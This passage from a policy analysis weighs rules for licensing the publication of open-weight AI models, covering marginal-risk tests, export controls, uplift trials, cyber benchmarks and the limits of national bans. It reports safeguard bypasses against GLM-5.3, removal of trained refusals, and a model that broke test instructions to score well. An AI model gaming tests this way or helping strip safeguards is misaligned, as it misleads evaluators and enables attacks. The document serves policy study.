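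A definition tied to the frontier can stop covering a model that is still dangerous to publish. Suppose Alder's virus model is among the best in the world this year, and next year three companies host much more capable ones with strong safeguards. Alder's model would no longer be at the frontier, but publishing it would be just as dangerous, because amateurs still couldn't download anything like it. Europe's fixed compute figure gives some protection against this. A country that relied only on comparison with the frontier would need a separate test for dangerous abilities, like the one in the Center's 2024 draft.

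### Rules tied to the best open model

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a pure marginal-risk clause. Signatories promise to protect the weights of their systemic-risk models from theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

Exempting inferior models is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one that is freely available. An equal model isn't exempt, which leaves a small safety margin. However, if Alder's model is worse than a downloadable model at mathematics, programming and law but far better at virology, its weights still need protecting. The exemption is safe only if "inferior" means inferior in every ability that could cause serious harm.

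The signatory compares its own model with those already published, and the EU's AI Office can question the comparison. The baseline rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, so one reckless release loosens the security duty for every signatory with a weaker model, even if the reckless developer never signed the Code. This does limited damage, because the stronger model is already public and most companies guard their weights for commercial reasons anyway.

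The United States briefly had an export rule built on similar reasoning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, was issued in the last days of the Biden administration and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some allied countries. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The rule did not cover open weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

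The baseline was tied to the strongest open model because, if a foreign military can download a strong model, stopping an American company from selling it a weaker one achieves nothing. The Bureau would have administered the baseline, but each stronger open model would have raised it, so a single foreign release could have freed every weaker American model from the licence requirement.

The rule also treated publication more leniently than a private sale. Alder might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. This left a large gap in the export controls. A company with several closed models could even have exempted the weaker ones from the controls by publishing the strongest.

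| Provision | Who sets the baseline | When it moves | Whether one reckless release loosens the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, public information | The legislature defines it and the developer applies it | As non-AI sources appear | Not directly, but people could post a model's answers online |
| FRONTIER Act, assistance that is "not publicly available" | The developer or the government, and then a court | Continuously | Quite possibly, for weapons |
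| FRONTIER Act, benefits against risks | Assessors licensed by the Commerce Department | At least every six months | Yes, if assessors count only added risk |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The European Commission | With the frontier, except for the compute figure | Rarely |
| EU Code of Practice, security | The signatory, subject to the AI Office | When anyone publishes a stronger model | Yes, for weaker models |
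| Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | The Bureau of Industry and Security | When anyone publishes a stronger model | Yes, for weaker closed models |

The Code and the Diffusion Rule apply the marginal-risk comparison to guarding or exporting closed weights, where a mistake exposes a company's model to a thief or a foreign buyer. A law on publication would have to be stricter, because a mistake would give the model to everyone.

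### Releasing a model in stages

*Beyond the Binary* proposes several levels of access instead of a choice between publishing weights and keeping them private. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would develop risk thresholds and testing methods. Most models could remain openly downloadable, and existing ones would not necessarily have to be withdrawn. If a frontier model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could restrict downloads to verified researchers. This would follow the example of medical archives such as UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to sensitive data.

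A developer could also offer a sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers can experiment with a model without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The proposal is based on absolute risk. Developers would have to show that a release is safe, and precedent would not count as a reason for openness, so a rival's earlier release would not help Alder. The proposal cites the mismatch between Opus 4 and R1 as evidence that developers need common standards. A supporter of the marginal-risk argument could reply that once R1 was public, a standard for Opus 4 had to take R1 into account.

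Staged release is still useful under either approach because it gives officials options between approval and refusal, but the weights can leak. If each research group that downloads them has a 0.5% chance a year of letting them leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5% with ten groups and about 63% with 200. Verified downloads therefore suit a small number of careful recipients, and a sandbox is better for a large number. A leak would also count as a public release under a rule tied to the best downloadable model, so one careless laboratory could change what other developers are allowed to do.

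Özcan and colleagues admit that these arrangements cost money and need continuing supervision. They leave it to the safety institutes to set the thresholds, but the institutes have different priorities. The British institute concentrates on the dangers of frontier models, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications. Two institutes could easily put the same model in different tiers, and since anyone can copy published weights across borders, the more lenient decision would in effect apply everywhere.

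### An illustrative redraft of the open-source clause

The Center's 2024 draft requires panels to consider the risks and benefits of open systems fairly, but none of the factors that Mowshowitz reports covers what the public can already obtain. The illustrative version of section 8(k) below would make that the main test. Neither the Center nor any legislator has proposed it.

1. A panel shall approve publication of Tier 3 weights if the applicant shows that the model, with its safeguards removed and after reasonable fine-tuning, would add no more than the release limit to any major security risk.
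2. The panel shall compare the model with everything the public can already obtain, including search engines, hosted models and downloadable weights. It shall count downloadable weights only if they have been public for six months and the agency has tested them.
3. The panel shall not count weights that the applicant or its affiliates published earlier, or weights that anyone published in breach of this Act.
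4. All approvals under this section together shall not add more than the shared limit. The agency may restore part of that limit when new defences reduce the risk.
5. An approval takes effect after 30 days. It covers everyone who later holds or fine-tunes the published weights.
6. The agency may apply the same test to listed classes of smaller specialised models, such as those trained mainly on the genes of viruses.

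Suppose the release limit is an increase of 0.02 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack, and the shared limit is 0.05 points. In the earlier invented example, the chance is 0.40% with Alder's model public. If nothing comparable is available, the baseline is 0.16%. The release then adds 0.24 points, twelve times the release limit, so the panel refuses it. If a foreign company published an equal model a year ago, the baseline is 0.39%. The release then adds only 0.01 points, so the panel approves it. Five such releases would use up the shared limit, and the panel would refuse a sixth unless defences had improved.

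If an American rival had published the equivalent model without a permit, the panel would ignore that model and refuse Alder a permit. The refusal would prevent little harm directly, but it is meant to deter companies from breaking the law to make their partners' releases legal.

Because the panel ignores a developer's own earlier weights, the developer cannot split one dangerous release into several small ones. If Alder tried to publish three versions that each added 0.01 points, the panel would measure the third against a world without the first two, find that it added 0.03 points, and refuse it.

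| Release | Likely result under the 2024 draft | Result under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| High tier, nothing comparable public | Refusal | Refusal |
| High tier, equal foreign weights already public | Refusal | Approval, until the shared limit is used up |
| High tier only for being near the frontier, with no dangerous ability | Uncertain, since it fails five of the eight deployment considerations | Approval |
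| Small virus model that adds a lot of risk | No permit needed | Refusal, if the agency has listed its class |
| Small model that adds almost no risk | No permit needed | No permit needed, unless its class is listed |

Under the redraft, Alder would no longer lose points for being unable to trace users or shut down their copies. Those weaknesses would count against it only through the harm they made possible. People who downloaded an approved model would also be safe from prosecution for possessing it, which the 2024 draft leaves in doubt.

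Such small additions would be hard to measure. An agency might give one group of novices the tools already available and another group Alder's model as well, then compare how many in each group can complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one. If 30 out of 100 succeed without Alder's model and 35 out of 100 with it, the five-point difference could easily be chance. To measure a difference to within five points at the usual 95% confidence level, the agency would need about 650 people in each group. Officials would then need a good deal of guesswork to convert the result into a yearly chance of an attack.

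So many applications would depend on who has the burden of proof. The redraft puts it on Alder, which would have to pay for a large trial or find a cheaper way to show that its model adds almost no risk, for instance by proving that the model has very little knowledge of virology. If the agency instead had to prove that the model was dangerous, Alder could publish the weights after an inconclusive trial.

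The wording about downloadable weights would probably attract the most lobbying. If Congress deleted it, the panel would compare Alder's model with search engines and hosted models even when equal weights had been online for years, and Alder would fail by the same 0.24 points as if it had released first. If Congress instead deleted the six-month wait and the testing requirement, a foreign release could justify an American one the next day, before anyone had checked that the two models were equal.

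## Evidence on how much danger published weights add

A panel deciding whether Alder's model adds danger would find a good deal of research on what open models can do, but much less on what changes when somebody publishes one. Much of the recent testing concerns hacking, partly because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

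In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst with little knowledge of security and others to a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, hosted models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

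The other test used simulated corporate networks. The main one, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI thinks this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills. Nobody was defending the networks, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-run company.

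The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

Epoch AI's latest estimate looks less favourable to open models. Lee and Barry (2026) combined several hacking benchmarks into one index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

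Epoch's figure seems to differ from AISI's partly because AISI measures from one release date to another, while Epoch counts back from October, when it published. Z.AI had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so counting between announcements would give a gap of about four or five months, well within AISI's range.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 tests | Hacking | 6–10 |
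| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Hacking, 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |

So open models have closed some of the gap in hacking by AISI's measure, but not in general ability by Epoch's. All these figures share a possible bias, which the forum post *How far behind are open models?* calls the winner's curse. The first model to pass a given score often does so partly by luck. Testers usually run more hosted models than open ones, so a hosted model is more likely to pass early by luck, which makes the gap look longer than it is. AISI's tests probably also overstate the gap, because the institute did little to get the best performance from the open models.

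Lag in months is also a poor measure of danger, because the frontier doesn't advance evenly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A four-month lag meant a much larger gap in ability just after those jumps than just before them. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would make the same jump. On Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 by October.

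If "very near the frontier" in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft means within six months, GLM-5.2's results on AISI's short tasks would put it in Tier 3, but its results on AISI's networks might not.

Training compute is an even less reliable guide. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scores far above the original GPT-4 but took less than a quarter of the compute, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4 and miss gpt-oss-120b.

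### What government testers found in Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese open models and compares them with American hosted ones. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but behind the leading American models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees closely with the British estimate. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw, and its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview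 scored 57%.

CAISI ran these tests with the American models' outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare what models can do, but it can't measure how much danger publication adds, because a criminal using a hosted model would face those safeguards.

CAISI tested safeguards separately, on the publicly available versions of the models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without any stated bad intent. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The graders didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that they were useful.

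All the tests of GLM-5.2 left its trained refusals in place. Downloaders can remove these, so CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A licensing panel should want an upper bound.

Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, gives a rough idea of how much one more open release adds to those already public. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for a month. It did not gain full control of the target program on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while the best hosted models did so on about 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

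Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack from start to finish once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, failed attempts might set off alarms, which the simulation didn't have.

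These results suggest that supporters of open release can't assume each new model merely duplicates the last. The second model was noticeably better, so it probably added some risk beyond that of existing weights. But a regulator can't infer from six extra steps on an undefended network how many more companies will be robbed.

GLM-5.3 soon overtook Kimi K3. Z.AI's safety evaluations delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

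Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Still, this comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of publication than a capability score does, because it shows what an attacker could get out of each model as released. It doesn't show how well Claude would hold up against a patient attacker using methods chosen for Claude.

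High scores can also overstate what a model can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but also that it broke its instructions in some tests. If a rule puts a model in a high tier for scoring 80% on a benchmark, somebody has to check that the model reached that score without breaking the test's instructions.

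### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they also let the model browse the web. In effect, they were imitating a well-funded attacker with OpenAI's expertise.

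They then compared the altered gpt-oss with two baselines. It did worse than the first, o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. The second was open-weight models that people could already download, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better than these at biology, but on most tests at least one existing open model came close to it. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish.

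The comparison with o3 is about absolute risk, and the one with DeepSeek and the other models is about marginal risk. OpenAI's model passed both, so the study doesn't show what the company would have done if the model had passed only one.

In the second comparison, OpenAI used its own model at its most dangerous but mostly used rival models as their developers had released them. An attacker could have altered those models too, so gpt-oss may have added even less danger than the study suggests.

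However, OpenAI had an interest in the study's result and chose the tests itself. The biology tests were mainly questions about laboratory work, and no novice used the model in a laboratory. The study covered only two kinds of danger, and its result depended on which models DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had already published by August 2025.

gpt-oss-120b, trained with an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would have entered Tier 2 of the Center's 2024 draft by compute. Its MMLU score of about 90% would have put it in Tier 3 if the draft's benchmarks included MMLU. A panel could then have given OpenAI credit for the comparison with o3, but would have had no obvious way to count the comparison with rival open models. A rule that counted both would need a test much like this one, repeated for each release by someone other than the developer.

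### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

OpenAI's study measures how dangerous an open model can become. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to lower that maximum danger. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

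The filtered models had little knowledge of the removed subject and did about as well as the other models on everything else the researchers tested. They still resisted relearning the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added at the end of training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

This supports the reply to Mowshowitz that an open developer can take lasting measures against misuse. If a filtered model still performs poorly on virology after a serious attempt to train it on the subject, the developer can offer that result to a panel as evidence.

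But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers gave it to them. A model that has never learned a procedure may be able to read it on a website and explain it. A regulator would therefore have to test a filtered model with web search attached, since an attacker could attach it too. Filtering helps most with information that is hard to find, and the model adds less danger anyway when the information is easy to find.

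The models were also small, each trained with roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fortieth of the Center's lowest compute threshold. A much larger model might infer from general biology what the filter had removed. The researchers did not test the method on hacking. A law that gave every developer automatic credit for filtering would therefore rely on a result from small models in one field.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an assessment of specialised AI tools for biology in which 23% of the most capable had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those high-misuse tools were fully open. In a larger survey of 375 biological tools, only 3% had any safeguards. Many of these tools, like the laboratory's small virus model, would fall below every compute threshold in the American bills, which leaves another gap in the tiers.

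### Trials with novices

Benchmarks test the model, but amateurs would also need to be able to do laboratory work to carry out a biological attack. Two studies published in early 2026 tested people, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to leading AI models and the internet and the other with access only to the internet. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

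The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an increase of six percentage points in the completion rate, enough to nearly double it. The result therefore doesn't prove that AI is no help, but it does count against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist within a summer.

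The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested participants only at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had experts' results for four sets of problems, and the novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI, on three of them.

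The most likely explanation for the difference is that planning and answering questions are easier to hand over to a model than pipetting. If so, written benchmarks overstate how much a model helps with hands-on lab work, and a tier rule based on them would put models in the high tier too early. A cautious legislature may want that, but it should make the choice knowingly.

Neither trial measured how much danger publishing weights adds, because both compared AI with the internet rather than with the AI people can already use. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If a hosted model already gives a novice most of that help, an open model of the same ability adds less danger than its developer's critics suppose.

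The models in both trials are also well behind today's. As models improve, it is better to repeat the trial, as Hong and colleagues' design would allow, than to keep citing a null result from mid-2025.

### Misuse so far

The clearest evidence of harm involves AI-generated images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts examined about 11,000 that seemed most likely to be illegal and confirmed that nearly 3,000 were. Offenders were using image models that anyone could download and adapt. This is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that open image models add considerable risk. However, the models involved would have fallen below every compute threshold in the American bills.

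Hacking with open models is less well documented. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malicious software called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. The software used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for searching infected computers. The commands were simple enough that the hackers could have written them themselves. The hackers also accessed the model through Hugging Face's online service instead of running a private copy, so a company could have blocked them.

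A month later, the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware powered by gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models OpenAI had just published. It turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University. Reports of a new kind of attack are worth checking before regulators use them as evidence.

Attackers also use hosted models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation, and had broken into a few of them. Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that hosting didn't prevent the attacks, though Anthropic did notice the campaign and close the accounts.

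The release of GLM-5.3 was closer to a natural experiment, since it made hacking abilities near those of Mythos Preview available to anyone. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, wrote that more than a month after the weights came out there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought that even publishing Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster.

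After a wave of serious software flaws that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and granted that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead.

October is weak evidence for either side. A newly disclosed flaw may mean that a defender found it before attackers did. Anthropic's partners had used the restricted-access model Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By October, customers could also use hosted models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which score 171 on Epoch's hacking index, compared with 160 for GLM-5.3. An increase in attacks would not by itself show which models the attackers had used.

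An experiment by Epoch shows more precisely how an open model could cause harm. The makers of the Firefox browser often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into attacks that worked on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, and required the victim only to visit a web page.

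This is strong evidence of capability because the attacks worked on real software, but the researchers ran a controlled test and attacked nobody, so it does not show misuse. To estimate how much misuse would follow, a regulator would need to know how many criminals lacked this ability before, how many would now pay $1,000 for it, and whether software makers could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Faster delivery, if possible, might prevent more harm than refusing to license one model.

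Published weights also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He is probably right about hospitals, but a tier rule based only on attacks would still leave out a real benefit of publication.

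### What the tests leave out

The most useful experiment not yet run would give three groups of people the same harmless task. The first group would have hosted models with their safeguards on, the second would also have the open models already available, and the third would have all of these plus the new model with its refusals removed. The difference between the second and third groups' results would show how much help publication adds. Measuring a five-point difference would take about 650 people per group, or nearly 2,000 in all, almost thirteen times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Developers are unlikely to pay for a trial of that size before every release.

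Regulators could test hacking risk more cheaply by running the altered open model against networks with working alarms and human defenders, then comparing its results with those of hosted models in the form customers get. The British and American institutes already have most of the equipment.

The added danger is harder to estimate for biology. The recent government estimates of the gap in months cover hacking and general ability, and AISI warns against applying its figure to anything else. A panel asked about Alder's virus model in December 2026 would have detailed scores for how well open models attack Chrome, but little on biology beyond trials of 2025's hosted models and a test whose answers weren't checked.

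Statistics on actual misuse have a different weakness, which is that they make hosted models look worse compared with open ones than they are. The developer of a hosted model may notice criminal use and publish a report, but when a criminal runs a private copy of an open model, the only traces may be on the victim's computer. Investigators often can't tell from those traces which model wrote a piece of code, or whether any model did. Lawmakers could reduce this bias by asking victims of serious attacks to share what they find with a public body, which would help whether or not publishing weights requires a licence.

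## Copies, foreign models and the reach of a national rule

A licensing law can stop publication only by acting on someone within the country's jurisdiction, such as the developer, a website that hosts the files, a cloud provider or a business that uses the model. Officials have the most power before release, when one company holds the weights, and much less once thousands of people have copies.

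### Where a ban can act

Before release, Alder's weights are on machines that Alder controls. Officials can refuse a permit or threaten the company's managers with prison, and if Alder obeys, nobody else gets the files. But officials need to learn of the release in time to act. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. If an American company kept to the same timetable, an agency that learned of the model from the announcement would have 11 days to act, but a review under S. 5616 could take 90 days. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft avoids this problem by making developers register before training and wait for approval.

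After release, the government can order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the files. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b about 100,000 times a day, so an order that arrived one day late could miss tens of thousands of copies, even allowing for repeat downloads. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Anyone with a copy can also post it on a foreign site.

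Regulators can act more effectively through cloud companies when the model is very large. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte of memory, which requires 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and most people would have to rent those chips. A company that sells ready-made access to an open model could stop offering it the same day. A company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know what its customers run on them and would have to inspect their files to find out. Smaller models largely escape this control because they need fewer chips. For example, gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte chip.

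Businesses are likely to obey a ban, but they may not know which models they are using. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a case from their investigation in which Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own-brand model on one of Moonshot's. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately.

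Many people conclude that a ban can't work once the weights are out. The reporter Tony Peng says that people share published weights around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The largest models take longer, since a terabyte takes over two hours to download at a gigabit per second, but that is still faster than any agency acts. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) replies that people say the same about gun bans, which he says work anyway. He thinks pressure on Hugging Face and the big cloud companies would drive a banned model underground, where ordinary users wouldn't want to go.

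He is right about ordinary users. But seizing a gun takes it out of circulation, while deleting a file leaves every other copy intact. How much this matters depends on the crime. Suppose the ban deters 900 of the 1,000 people who want to misuse a model. If they are fraudsters, the ban prevents most of the harm. If they want to start a pandemic, the remaining 100 may be enough. Late enforcement is therefore least useful against the rare disasters that the licensing drafts were mainly written to prevent.

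Export controls have similar limits. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. An export licence needs an identifiable sender who can refuse. A chip maker can refuse to ship, and the developer of a hosted model can refuse access. Nobody can do so once the files are on a public website, and the Diffusion Rule of 2025 did not cover published weights.

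Restricting sales to a foreign AI developer doesn't stop it from publishing model weights. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may sell to it. The listing can make it harder for Z.AI to buy chips, but the company still published the weights of GLM-5.3 this summer.

### How much delay a ban can buy

The strongest objection to a national rule is that it binds only domestic developers. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. If Congress forbids Alder to publish, an attacker can wait for a Chinese model that is just as good.

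The wait sets an upper limit on what the ban achieves:

longest delay = date a foreign equivalent is published − date Alder would have published

If the foreign model came first, the delay is zero. In the earlier invented example, releasing Alder's virus model adds 24 expected deaths a year if people otherwise have only web search and hosted models with safeguards, but only one if an equally capable model is already public.

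| When a foreign equivalent appears | Longest delay | Expected deaths avoided during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | None | None |
| After 4 months | 4 months | 8 |
| After 7 months | 7 months | 14 |
| After 21 months | 21 months | 42 |

The four- and seven-month gaps are the ends of AISI's range for how far open models trail hosted ones at hacking. Nobody has a comparable figure for virology. Seven months is also Epoch AI's average for how far Chinese models have trailed the American frontier since 2023, which Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress in April. The last row uses the gap underlying MIRI's estimate from early 2024, when a ban would have gained far more time.

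Even these figures overstate how long the ban would delay access, because they count from the release of the best hosted models, and American companies seldom publish weights that good. If Alder's model is four months behind the frontier and Chinese open models are six months behind, the ban delays access by two months. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees found that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Banning the publication of a model like that would probably cause no delay, unless it were unusually good at something dangerous that the ranking didn't measure.

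A ban on publishing frontier models looks better under this calculation. Suppose an American company would otherwise publish each new frontier model on the day it was finished, and Chinese developers took six months to match each one. A standing ban would then always keep attackers six months behind, because every new model would bring another delay.

But the ban on each model would also outlast its usefulness. After the Chinese equivalent appeared, the ban would still stop Americans from publishing or downloading Alder's version, while making almost nobody safer. The redrafted open-source clause avoids this by counting foreign weights once they have been public for six months and the agency has tested them. If the foreign model took six months to appear, Alder would wait about a year.

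### What the delay is worth

A few months can be valuable if defenders use them. By the House committees' count, Anthropic's partners had about five months to look for software flaws with Mythos Preview before anyone could use Z.AI's comparable open model. Attackers could not use the open model to exploit flaws repaired in that time on updated machines, but a hospital that installs updates once a year would have gained much less.

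Biological defences take longer to build. If laboratories that sell synthetic DNA needed 18 months to start screening all their orders, a four-month delay would cover less than a quarter of that time. A legislator who relies on this argument should be able to name the defence and say when it will be ready.

A second reply is that strong models still need scarce chips. The House Select Committee on China found that China cannot yet make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it wants, which leaves it dependent on foreign cloud computing. Chip controls could therefore lengthen the delay that a publication ban creates. If they increased China's lag from four months to seven, the ban in the example would prevent 14 deaths instead of 8.

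There is evidence against relying too heavily on export controls. The News reports that a US government commission on China concluded that the country's open ecosystem lets its developers work close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". Washington has also loosened its controls, approving exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip last December. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) finds that export controls can't secure a lasting American lead but can delay China, which is enough for present purposes.

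Chips are a much smaller obstacle to using a model than to training one. AISI's simulated attacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost little more than a dollar each. A shortage of chips might limit how many attacks a gang could run at once, but it wouldn't stop an attacker willing to run them one at a time.

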